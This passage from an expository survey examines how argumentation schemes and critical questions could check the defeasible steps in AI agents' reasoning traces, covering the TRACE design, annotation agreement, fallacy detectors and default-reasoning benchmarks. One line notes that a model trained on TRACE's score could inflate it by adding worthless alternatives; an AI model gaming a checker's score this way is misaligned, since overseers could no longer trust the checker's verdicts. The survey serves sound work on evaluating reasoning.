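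Lumer recognises that people rarely have such numbers and instead use phrases like "very good" or "quite likely". He considers a rough argument like this valid only if the full version behind it is valid. The full version includes the premise that we have listed all the relevant consequences. This premise is as hard to check as his earlier premise that we have no better information about a source.

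The numbers also depend on value judgements. When we set the loss from an attack at 400 and the gain from a release at 100, we decide how much the customers' security matters compared with the team's deadline. Lumer's scheme measures what is good for one person. He leaves balancing different people's interests to ethics, and his scheme alone would not stop an agent from giving the customers' losses a weight of zero. We could use a value-based argument to challenge that weight, then recalculate to see whether correcting it changes the decision.

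### Schemes as a screen: the TRACE proposal

If critical questions are good at finding weak points and formal methods are better at resolving some of them, a checker could use both. Chang and Chang design a system on this principle, called TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence). Its central object is a record, a structured file that describes one claim and the case for it. An agent may store a memory, approve a plan or make any other lasting change only if a record with a verdict supports it.

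For step 1, the main parts of the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and type | The upgrade broke the test; causal |
| Scheme | Correlation to cause |
| Premises | Builds with the upgrade fail more often |
| Unstated assumption | No common cause explains the difference |
| Defeater | Most of the upgraded builds had a full disk |
| Pearl's level | Counterfactual |
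| Causal graph | Two candidates, with the disk as common cause or as intermediate step |
| Is the effect determined? | No |
| Missing evidence | When the disks filled up |
| Repair | Read the disk log, or assign upgrades at random |
| Verdict | Defer |

Chang and Chang describe an eight-stage procedure for filling in the record. The first stage checks whether a text contains an argument. The next two extract the claim, premises and unstated assumptions, and split the argument by type of reasoning. The system then identifies the scheme, checks the argument against that scheme's critical questions, and applies a formal test if there is one. If a serious doubt remains and the stakes justify the extra work, models with opposing roles debate the claim. Finally, the system puts the surviving objections into an attack graph and works out a verdict.

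Chang and Chang summarise the division of labour between critical questions and formal tests as "schemes screen, families adjudicate". A family is a type of reasoning with its own standard, such as deductive, causal or practical reasoning. The critical question about a third factor has a formal counterpart in causal graph analysis, so TRACE uses the graph to settle it and counts any fault only once. Most questions in Walton's catalogue have no such counterpart, so the answer to the question is the verdict. Much of TRACE therefore still depends on the kind of judgement that schemes have always required.

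The system can accept a claim, accept it with a qualification, revise it, defer it or reject it, and one argument can receive several of these verdicts. Chang and Chang give the example of an argument that schools should pay for music lessons to improve maths results, because pupils who take them do better in maths. The system would provisionally accept that music students score higher, if the data support it. It would defer the implied claim that music lessons raise scores, because family income might explain the difference, and would request evidence such as a randomised trial. It would reject the recommendation as it stands, because it relies on the unproven causal claim and ignores alternatives such as extra maths teaching.

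The system applies what Chang and Chang call hard gates before computing an overall score. These catch premises without evidence, conclusions stronger than their support, claims about interventions that rest only on associations, and causal estimates more precise than the data allow. Good marks elsewhere cannot make up for failing a gate. Without gates, an argument could earn points by listing many alternative explanations and still present a correlation as a cause. Chang and Chang also advise against using the overall score as a training target, since a model could raise it by adding worthless alternatives.

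Another of their examples is an invented flood rescue. A forecasting program gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success on the shorter of two routes, but the conditions are unlike those for which the program is reliable. The forecast therefore fails a gate despite its high probability, and the system defers the claim and requests a current observation of the route. A drone finds debris in the channel, so the system rejects the shorter route and approves the longer one. The record keeps the original forecast and the reason for holding the boat back.

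A verdict on a claim is also separate from permission to act on it. The program that uses the record sets its own rules for acting, so one with stricter rules may not act on a claim that another would accept. Like the fuller label suggested earlier for step 1, this keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the stakes.

TRACE depends on accurate records. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a gate relies on what is in the record, so invented evidence can pass. The causal graph is a more difficult case, because an honest mistake there is enough to reverse the result. The formal test will correctly calculate that the upgrade has no effect if a model enters the full disk as a common cause, but an effect of 30 percentage points if the model enters it as an intermediate step. Chang and Chang argue that when all the evidence is observational and the debaters add no new assumptions, no debate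 can justify a more precise answer than the data and the existing assumptions allow.

The gate against passing off associations as interventions also requires the system to recognise which level a claim is on. Joshi and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models on this. Chang and Chang accept that the formal tests will check the wrong things if their system and human judges do not agree well enough on how to classify claims.

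Chang and Chang report no performance results. Their rescue figures are illustrations, and they present the design of the record as their contribution. They also propose a benchmark that would compare the design with alternatives, including a single model call that fills in the whole record at once. If that call does as well at a similar cost, they say, the eight stages are unjustified.

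## Can steps be matched to schemes and to the right questions?

So far we have made the coding agent's reasoning easy to question by writing it as three tidy steps and choosing a scheme for each. A real trace is running text, so before a checker can ask a critical question, someone has to cut the text into steps, supply the missing premises, name the scheme and fit its questions to the case. Chang and Chang's TRACE does most of this work in its early stages, and a mistake there can affect the verdict.

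### How much of a trace is non-deductive?

The case for schemes would be strongest if most steps in traces were non-deductive. That is plausible for an agent diagnosing a fault, but no published study appears to have measured how many steps are non-deductive.

Several studies label the contents of traces, but not by whether each step is deductive, inductive or abductive. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels each sentence by its phase of problem-solving. *OMEGA* (2025) sorts sentences of mathematical traces into conjecture, computation and other. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a whole chain of reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, or guesses an explanation first and then justifies it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed labels, with eight for steps and fourteen for the links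 between them. But its label "Reasoning" covers all three kinds of inference, so counting the steps with that label would not show how many are of each kind.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tried to tell deduction, induction and abduction apart, though only for whole traces. They ran Qwen3-14B on 750 tasks from three collections, one for each kind of reasoning, and sorted each trace by its similarity to short descriptions of the three kinds. The result matched the collection's intended kind in 42.5 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on every task. The weak match could also mean that the sorting doesn't work, since it relies on the model's internal states, and the paper's main finding is that such states reflect the format of a task and not the kind of reasoning.

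Ozeki and colleagues used human readers. Two annotators read 34 traces from a reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, and 34 from a non-reasoning model in the same family. They labelled each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for luck. If pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

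κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two people sort 100 steps into deductive and defeasible, and agree on 80. If each calls 50 of the steps defeasible, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. If each calls 90 of them defeasible, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and κ is −0.11. The raw agreement is the same, but in the second case the two people never label the same step deductive. Krippendorff's alpha (α), mentioned in the discussion of causal claims, is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it allows more than two annotators.

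Agreement between the annotators (κ) was only 0.29 on the reasoning model's traces and 0.15 on the other model's. They mostly disagreed about whether a trace was formal or mixed. They had also recorded whether each trace contained explicit logical wording, everyday wording or uncertainty. When the researchers rebuilt the labels from these records, κ rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. So for the reasoning model, much of the disagreement was about which label to give to cues that both annotators had seen.

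None of this shows how common defeasible steps are, because the tasks were short logic problems and the labels applied to whole traces. Ozeki and colleagues also define everyday logical reasoning as judging what follows from a statement on its natural reading, and explicitly exclude non-deductive inference.

VeriCoT, a checker that translates traces into logic, provides the closest thing we have to a measurement of how many steps are non-deductive. Fewer than 4 per cent of traces passed without added premises. But this doesn't give the share of non-deductive steps, because a single gap fails a whole trace, and a deductive argument that leaves out an obvious premise also fails. To measure that share directly, researchers would have to sample steps from the traces of working agents and have several people judge whether each conclusion could be false while its premises were true.

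### Agreeing on the scheme

In 2021 Jacky Visser, Walton and three co-authors published a collection of 413 arguments from the 2016 US election debates, with 60 different scheme labels based on Walton's work. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, indirectly tested some of these labels, along with others from the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. Their two annotators filled in the blanks in the schemes for 60 labelled arguments. For an argument from cause to effect, for example, they entered "people are pouring into the USA" as the cause and "Americans might lose their jobs" as the effect.

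People can apply a scheme consistently when it makes sense to them. The annotators' agreement on a sample of 174 blanks was 0.88, but both gave up on nine of the 60 arguments (15%) because they could not see how the text fitted the scheme that earlier annotators had assigned.

A shorter list of types does not guarantee agreement. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), two research assistants labelled the first, last and main argument in each of 50 legal submissions written by language models. They recorded whether each argument relied on the text of the law, its purpose, the legal system as a whole or precedent. Even with only four types, κ was 0.48 for the first argument, 0.49 for the last and 0.42 for the main one. One of the researchers then settled each disagreement by picking one of the two labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model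 from 2025, matched the settled labels for 70 per cent of first arguments, 60 per cent of last arguments and 50 per cent of main arguments. When the researchers reviewed some of its supposed errors, they usually found both labels reasonable.

Models also disagree with one another, especially about fine distinctions. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three models labelled 10,600 turns from conversations about giving to charity, using 41 persuasion strategies. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and from 0.44 to 0.62 after the researchers grouped the strategies into broad categories. A human expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84. This result looks better, but it is easier to accept a label as reasonable than to choose the same one independently.

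Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, got better agreement from a panel of three models by using very broad categories. The models sorted 1,126 arguments into inference, analogy, contradiction, case analysis or none of these. α was 0.71 overall, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.58 for everyday arguments and 0.55 for legal ones. The last two figures are lower partly because the models used the labels unevenly, as in the example of the 90 defeasible steps. But "inference" includes both strict deduction and defeasible argument from a general rule, and the models applied it to 94 per cent of the everyday arguments. Labelling step 2 an inference would therefore not be enough for a checker to choose which questions to ask.

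The models' labels do track differences in structure beyond wording. Legal experts had separately marked passages that cite an earlier case as authority and passages that cite one to show that it doesn't apply. Soares de Lima and colleagues predicted that the models would label the second kind as analogy, because it involves comparing two cases. The models did so for 11 of 22 such passages, missing half, but for only 4 of 79 passages that cited a case as authority.

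### Why disputed boundaries matter more than disputed names

If two labellers disagree about which scheme a step fits, a checker can often work around the disagreement by asking the questions for both schemes, as suggested earlier for step 2.

The scheme's name still matters if the checker turns the answers into a score. One component of the TRACE score is the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. For step 2, the agent's records might contain answers to all three questions about position to know but only four of the six about expert opinion, leaving open whether other experts agree and whether the maintainer tested version 4.1. On this component, step 2 would then score 100 per cent as an argument from position to know and 67 per cent as an argument from expert opinion.

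A dispute about where a step begins and ends is harder to work around, because the labellers are no longer judging the same thing. Consider three ways to cut the agent's reasoning about the maintainer's note:

- *One step*: the maintainer says 4.1 is stable, so it is safe. The expert-opinion scheme asks what the maintainer said that implies safety, which exposes the gap between "stable" and "safe".
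- *Two steps*: the maintainer says 4.1 is stable, so it is stable; it is stable, so it is safe. The first step passes that question. The second does not appeal to an expert at all, so the checker needs a different scheme to find the gap.
- *Part of a larger step*: the maintainer says 4.1 is stable and the team needs a release tonight, so go back to 4.1. This looks like practical inference, and none of that scheme's five questions asks how good the maintainer's word is.

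Agreement seems to be worse on where arguments begin and end than on what to call them. Suttle and Lillis also asked their two assistants to count the arguments in each submission, defining an argument as "a freestanding point which directly supports the overall position being advocated". The counts matched in one submission out of 50. One assistant consistently counted in larger units, so a stricter definition and some practice might remove much of the difference. Until then, the assistants may be labelling different passages when they label the "last argument".

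Lee and colleagues report much higher agreement on reasoning traces. In 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, α was 0.89 for the type of each step and 0.92 for the links between steps. However, one of the researchers had divided every trace into steps beforehand, and all the annotators used that division. The result shows that people can agree on what steps do once the boundaries are fixed, but not that they would choose the same boundaries themselves.

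Their rule was to treat a sentence as one step unless its parts did different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Applying this rule takes judgement, whereas *OMEGA* simply splits the text wherever a line break follows a full stop. Everyone who uses the *OMEGA* rule will get the same steps, but it can merge two inferences on one line or split an inference that runs over several lines.

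Cutting a trace into more steps also gives a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of good steps, each independently of the others. A faultless trace then has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if we cut it into 10 steps, and a 79 per cent chance if we cut it into 30. Real traces can have far more steps. Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ averaged 456 steps per competition mathematics problem.

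A checker does not need to question all of these steps, since many are plans, restatements or abandoned attempts. In the reasoning models' traces, 80 per cent of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. To skip those errors, the checker must know which steps the answer depends on. The best models were less accurate at identifying these links than at labelling step types, with F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.87 against the human annotations.

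### Recovering unstated premises

Even when people agree where a step begins and ends, it may have an unstated premise. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) applies Walton's schemes to enthymemes on social media, on the grounds that every argument relies on some pattern of inference. A scheme lists the premises that an argument of its kind needs, which can help a reader see which one is missing. But fallacious arguments can also fit the schemes, as the paper points out, so supplying the missing premise does not show that the argument is good.

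Two readers can also agree that a premise is missing but disagree about what it is. In step 1, where the agent blames the upgrade for the failed test, one reader might supply "nothing else relevant changed overnight", while another might supply "new test failures after an upgrade are usually due to the upgrade". Both readings are reasonable. A checker would test the first premise by examining the server, where it might find the full disk, and the second by examining the records of past failures. It could test both, but if one was false, it would not know whether the agent had relied on that premise.

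### Template questions and model-written questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a collection of good critical questions against which to test language models. They did this in two ways, using 21 passages from the debates.

The first method filled in the blanks in Walton's questions with details from each argument. For the argument about immigration and jobs, this produced the question of whether other factors could be interfering with the loss of jobs. The method gave 129 questions for 51 arguments. The researchers had to correct 39 per cent of the questions by hand, mostly for grammar, and discarded ten as meaningless.

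The second was to ask two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, what critical questions the passages raised. The models wrote 495 questions. The researchers removed those that would have suited any text, brought in new topics or attacked claims the speaker had not made. They linked the rest to particular arguments where they could. They kept a linked question that matched none of the templates only if its answer could make the argument less acceptable. Two annotators applying this test reached an agreement of 0.65. After all the filtering, 137 questions (28 per cent) remained.

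The two methods produced different kinds of question. In the table, a model-written question that addresses several arguments counts once for each.

| What the question is about | Template questions | Valid model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions of terms | 0% | 16% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
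| Sources | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

Only a quarter of the valid model-written questions had a counterpart among the templates. The models' questions about definitions would be valuable for step 2, where "What does the maintainer mean by 'stable'?" addresses the weak point. But the two models rarely generated questions about exceptions or sources, which the templates did supply and which are the most likely to reveal an undercutting defeater, such as a full disk or a maintainer who never tests releases. Newer models may differ.

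*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) is a larger study, with almost 5,000 questions about 220 passages. Journalists and fact-checkers sorted the questions into three groups. A *useful* question has an answer that could challenge an argument in the passage. An *unhelpful* question is valid but unlikely to do so. An *invalid* question cannot challenge any of the arguments, for example because it is off topic or only tests reading comprehension. Agreement between annotators reached a κ of 0.54 only after three rounds of work on the guidelines. Of the questions, 61 per cent were useful, 23 per cent unhelpful and 16 per cent invalid.

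This definition suits the researchers' aim of making readers think before they accept an argument, but it is too weak for a checker. "Did the maintainer test 4.1?" is a useful question whether or not the maintainer did, so a sound step can prompt as many useful questions as a bad one. The question helps a checker only once it has been answered.

### Does knowing the scheme help?

In 2025, thirteen teams competed to write three useful questions for each of 34 passages from this collection. The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, scored 67.6 per cent, with 69 useful questions out of 102. Their three entries had scored only 36 to 50 per cent under automatic scoring, which looks for a similar question among those that people have already labelled. It found no match for 28 to 36 per cent of their questions, and the score rose when people read the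 unmatched questions. Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, came fourth with 60 useful, 25 unhelpful and 17 invalid questions.

Both teams tested whether it helped to tell the model which schemes a passage contained. Favero and colleagues used one small model to write questions and another to choose the best three. The table gives their automatic scores on 79 passages set aside for testing.

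| What the question-writing model received | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All the passage's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| One prompt without schemes and one with, results pooled | 62.4% |

Schemes did not help on their own. Pooling questions written with and without schemes did better, which fits the earlier finding that templates and models produce questions about different things, but the gain over using no schemes was about 11 questions out of 237. Pooling also gave the second model more questions to choose from. This is probably not the whole explanation, because writing more questions per prompt brought no improvement in a separate test. Favero and colleagues did not test a pool of two sets that were both written without schemes. They point out that 81 per cent of the questions selected from the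 pool came from the prompt with schemes, but the model that selected them was also given descriptions of the schemes, which may have biased its choice.

Zhou and colleagues found that simply asking a model for questions worked about as well as their best scheme-based method: 72.0 per cent of the questions were useful, against 72.2 per cent. The scheme-based method produced fewer questions labelled unhelpful or invalid (12 per cent against 18 per cent), but more that the automatic scoring could not match to a labelled question. Models had written three-quarters of the labelled questions, so the scoring may favour the kind of question a model writes without guidance.

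Poorly matched scheme definitions made the model's questions less useful. Four of the scheme names in the data do not appear in Walton's book, so the team at first gave the model the definitions of schemes with similar names. When they removed these definitions and the model worked from the passage alone, the share of useful questions rose from 68.3 to 72.2 per cent.

In both experiments, people had already labelled the schemes in the data. A checker of traces would first have to find the arguments in a new text and identify their schemes, which neither team had to do. Judging by the agreement figures for people and models, an automatic labeller would sometimes choose the wrong scheme, and Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that a wrong template can be worse than none. Nobody in these studies tried the method on an agent's trace. The passages were political debates and online comments,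 where a question can be useful even if nobody looks up the answer.

Favero and colleagues found that a small model could write enough good questions for almost every passage, but the model choosing among them did little better than chance. When three of the eight questions per passage were chosen at random, 55.9 per cent were useful, compared with 59.3 per cent when the model chose and 93.5 per cent for a perfect selector. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness in their 2025 study. When they asked models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, κ with human judgements was never above 0.1. Current models would probably do better. A checker could also avoid the choice by asking all eight questions, but it would then have to find eight answers and decide which of them counted against the step.

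## Can models tell whether a defeasible step holds up?

Asking whether the maintainer tested version 4.1 helps only if the checker can then judge the step correctly. It has to accept a maintainer's word only if the maintainer tested the release, although the argument has the same form either way. It also has to change its verdict on step 1 when someone finds the full disk, but not when someone finds something irrelevant. Researchers have tested language models on both abilities, though mostly with arguments written for the purpose rather than steps from real traces.

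### Good and bad uses of the same scheme

Much of the evidence on the first ability comes from research on detecting fallacies, many of which are misuses of a scheme. For example, a fallacious appeal to authority is an argument from expert opinion that fails a critical question, perhaps because the person cited is not an expert on the subject.

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, wrote 14 short arguments, one good and one bad for each of seven schemes. In the good argument from expert opinion, a professor of virology says that sneezing can spread viruses. In the bad one, Stephen Hawking says that AI could end the human race, and one premise is the false claim that he is an expert on AI. The researchers gave the arguments to GPT-4 and to RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to detect fallacies. One task was to classify each argument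 as a fallacy or not, and the other was to label it with one of four named fallacies or "none".

| Model and task | Good arguments wrongly flagged | Bad arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fallacy or not | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| RoBERTa, name the fallacy | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or not | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-4, name the fallacy | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

GPT-4 flagged every bad argument, but when it had to name the fallacy, it also flagged most of the good ones. Fourteen arguments are too few to estimate error rates, but a much larger study found the same problem and looked for its cause.

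Test sets for fallacy detectors typically contain examples of several fallacies and a "valid" class, which holds whatever the collectors did not label as a fallacy. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators read 183 items from the "valid" classes of four such sets. Only three items correctly used the same argument scheme as one of the fallacies. The others were arguments of different kinds, bare opinions, fragments and off-topic remarks. A detector that flagged every appeal to an expert, good or bad, would therefore lose few points.

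To supply the missing items, the researchers took fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles that covers eight fallacies. For each comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic, of similar length and in the same casual style:

- A *matched* argument reaches the same conclusion by the same scheme, but answers the critical question that the original fails. If the original cites a talk-show host on the climate, the matched argument might cite a climatologist.
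- A *control* argument is also meant to be valid but uses one of the other seven schemes, such as a generalisation from a sample.

A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that did not follow the instructions, which left 655 matched arguments and 738 controls.

The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model trained on CoCoLoFa to label each comment with one of the eight fallacies or "none". It flagged 16.6 per cent of CoCoLoFa's own valid items but 58.9 per cent of the matched arguments. A detector trained and tested on Reddit comments showed a larger rise, from 5.7 to 62.0 per cent.

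The controls help to explain these errors. The detector labelled 85.9 per cent of the controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4 per cent with the fallacy in the original comment. It gave the original's label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to controls. If carefully written arguments were just hard to classify, its mistakes on the controls should have been more varied. Singh and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. A checker like this would flag step 2 as an appeal to authority whether or not the maintainer had tested 4.1.

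The comparison is slightly less clean than the researchers suggest, because the two sets of instructions differed in more than the scheme. For the controls, Gemini had to check that a reader would recognise the new scheme, but the matched arguments had no such check. This may partly explain why the detector flagged even more of the controls, 93.5 per cent. Some of those flags were right, since annotators judged only 31 of 40 sampled controls valid. But if that sample is representative, the detector must have flagged about nine in ten of the valid controls, even if it flagged every invalid one.

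The evidence from the matched arguments is stronger. Three other annotators accepted 67 of the 72 as valid. The detector flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments that came from CoCoLoFa.

Two checks suggest that generated arguments are harder to judge than natural ones, but that the detector also flags some valid natural arguments as fallacies. The researchers found 13 valid arguments in existing collections that used a fallacy's scheme correctly. The detector flagged seven of these, and 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the eight schemes. The second check used the valid class from Touché 2026, a competition whose organisers chose valid arguments for their resemblance to fallacies. The detector trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 26.2 per cent of these. On Reddit comments, the closest comparison, it flagged 16.3 per cent of ordinary valid items and 42.9 per cent of generated matched ones. A detector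 in everyday use would therefore probably flag fewer than 58.9 per cent of good arguments, but more than the standard test sets imply.

### Naming a fallacy and judging an argument

Singh and colleagues gave the same items to three general-purpose models, which had to answer without reasoning first. The middle columns of the table show the results when the models had to choose one of the eight fallacies or "none", and the last column shows the results when they only had to say whether the argument contained a fallacy.

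| Model | Ordinary valid items flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Matched minus ordinary, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

When they had to name a fallacy, the two Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary ones, though the difference was much smaller than for ModernBERT. Qwen showed almost no difference. All three still recognised schemes. On controls, they chose the fallacy for the argument's actual scheme 70 to 86 points more often than the original fallacy.

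With the yes-or-no question, the result reversed, and all three models flagged matched arguments less often than ordinary ones. The researchers think a model that must name a fallacy tends to pick out arguments that look like one on the list, and most ordinary comments don't. Another possible reason is that some ordinary comments contain poor reasoning that none of the eight labels covers, so "yes" is not always a mistake. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 also wrongly flagged fewer good arguments when it did not have to name the fallacy.

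This suggests that a checker should not ask a model which fallacy a step commits and then reject the step if the model names one. But the comparison includes only valid arguments, so it doesn't show how many real fallacies the models would catch with the yes-or-no question. It also doesn't show how they would do if they could reason first. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, which gives some reason to expect better results from stronger models.

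To tell a good use of a scheme from a bad one, a model also often needs facts that aren't in the text, such as the maintainer's test results, and better reasoning can't supply them. The matched argument about the climate is valid if the person it cites is a climatologist, but a model can't confirm that from the text alone. The Hawking argument was bad because its premise about his expertise was false.

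### Answering the critical questions first

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, propose a method that checks an argument against the critical questions for its scheme. One model identifies the scheme, the system looks up the questions, and another model answers each one "yes" or "no". The argument is suspect if any question gets an unfavourable answer, and the user can see which one.

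An OpenAI model wrote 4,000 arguments for training and testing the method, covering 20 schemes and 100 topics, and annotators kept 3,566 of them. For ten of the schemes, annotators also answered the critical questions and wrote down their evidence. Their agreement on the answers was only moderate (κ = 0.42), even when "possibly yes" counted as "yes" and "possibly no" as "no", so the right answer is often uncertain for people too.

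The first stage identified the scheme with an F1 score of 0.99 on these textbook-style arguments, but only 0.01 on arguments from real broadcast debates. The debate score rose to 0.45 after the researchers merged the 20 schemes into eight groups and trained the model on some of the debates. The textbook arguments state every premise, while speakers leave most of them out. For example, a generated argument from waste explains that stopping now would squander past efforts. The speaker in the debate says only that "there is still work to do", because people need to embed their successes. Many steps in a trace are closer to the speaker's version, with premises left unstated.

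In the second stage, a version of RoBERTa trained on the task scored 0.71 at answering the questions, and 0.74 when it also saw the annotators' evidence. GPT-4 scored about 0.63 with or without the evidence. The researchers supplied this evidence, so the test didn't measure whether models could find it. The general-purpose models also answered "yes" too often, including to 53.3 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A wrong "yes" to "Is the source reliable?" means accepting a bad argument, but a wrong "yes" to "Are there differences between the two cases that weaken the comparison?" means rejecting a good one, so a checker has to record which answer to each question supports the argument. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

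A checker that answers most questions correctly can still reject most good steps if one unfavourable answer is enough to reject a step. Suppose that it answers each question about a good step correctly 75 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. If it treats step 2 as an argument from position to know, which has three questions, a good step has a 42 per cent chance of passing (0.75³). If it treats the same step as an argument from expert opinion, which has six questions, the chance falls to 18 per cent (0.75⁶). The method would be more useful if it weighed the answers, or checked an unfavourable one before rejecting the step.

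### Why false alarms matter so much

False alarms are a particular problem when most steps are good. Suppose 5 per cent of the steps in an agent's traces are bad, and a checker catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of the good ones. Among 1,000 steps, it catches 40 of the 50 bad ones and flags 190 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17 per cent, are right.

In general, if a share b of the steps is bad and the checker flags a share s of the bad steps and a share f of the good ones, the proportion of its flags that are right is

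bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The next table varies only f, the false-positive rate, and keeps b at 5 per cent and s at 80 per cent. The last two values of f are the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and ModernBERT on the matched arguments. A real trace would also contain easier steps, so these two rows show how bad the results could be and are not predictions.

| Good steps flagged | Flags per 1,000 steps | Flags that are right |
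|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 80 | 50% |
| 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 37.6% | 397 | 10% |
| 58.9% | 600 | 7% |

At least half of the checker's flags would be right only if it flagged no more than about one good step in 24. A test set can hide this problem. If half the test items are bad, the checker with a 20 per cent false-positive rate will be right in 80 per cent of its flags, but on the agent's traces five out of six of its flags will be wrong.

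One remedy is to run a second check on every flagged step. If the second checker had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would confirm 32 of the 40 bad steps and 38 of the 190 good ones, so 46 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But two models that both react to the scheme will tend to flag the same good appeals to experts, so the second check will remove few false alarms. A second check that looks up the maintainer's test results is more likely to make different mistakes from the first.

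### Drawing conclusions from rules with exceptions

A checker also needs to be able to revise a conclusion when, and only when, new information defeats it. People may disagree about whether this has happened in everyday cases, so some researchers use simple formal problems whose answers logicians agree on or a program can compute.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models with generics, general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". They used 20 patterns of inference, with at least 20 examples of each, and asked the models whether one could "defeasibly infer" a conclusion from the premises. The answer key comes from expert judgements in the logic literature, and the main scores cover the 15 patterns the researchers considered uncontroversial. The table shows the 28 models' average score on three of these.

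| Premises | Conclusion | Right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies | Yes | 81% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety does not fly. | Tweety flies | No | 87% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy blocks. A is not on the table. | B is on the table | Yes | 59% |

The third pattern tests whether a model ignores an exception that concerns something else, and many models did badly on it. Overall, the best models did very well when they answered immediately, with Claude 3 Opus scoring 96.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and the original GPT-4 93.5. A model that always said "yes" would score about 80 per cent, because that is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns.

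Asking the models to reason step by step before answering usually lowered their scores. Of the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent, 14 did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. Across all 18, scores fell by an average of 11.1 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, GPT-4 lost 12.6 points, and two Llama 2 models lost more than 40. Both versions of GPT-4o improved, one by 17.4 points.

The researchers read wrong answers from three of the models to find the errors. In some, the model treated "birds fly" as a claim about all birds, so that any exception refuted it. In others, it demanded a deductive proof, or rejected a generic because it might not be true of enough cases. In some, the individual steps were reasonable but the final answer contradicted them. A checker that made the first two mistakes would reject step 1 merely because something other than the upgrade could have broken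 the test.

The models also had trouble separating the two standards when they answered directly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked them whether "Tweety flies" follows *deductively* from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". It doesn't, because Tweety might be a penguin, but the models answered questions of this pattern correctly only 25 per cent of the time on average. Some of their success with the defeasible version may therefore have come from a tendency to answer "yes".

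The study covered only models from 2024 or earlier, none of which were trained to reason at length. Its warning about chain-of-thought prompting applies to those older models, and later tests of reasoning models gave different results.

### Changing an answer when evidence arrives

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested revision more directly, by giving models new information one piece at a time. A program generates a conversation that begins with some general rules and a question, then adds facts and repeats the question after each one. The things in the conversation have invented names such as "Kitylu", so models can't rely on what they know about real animals or tools. A simplified example might go like this:

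1. Red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects generally stack well. The Kitylu is red. Does it stack well? (Yes.)
2. The Kitylu is also heavy. Does it stack well? (Still yes, because no rule connects weight with stacking.)
3. The Kitylu does not stack well. Does it stack well? (No.)

The program computes the correct answer by tracing the rules as paths through a graph. Information about a narrower class overrides information about a broader one, and a direct statement about the object overrides both. If two conflicting paths are equally specific, the answer is "unknown". In problems about chains of rules, the models also had to classify each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. The full test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

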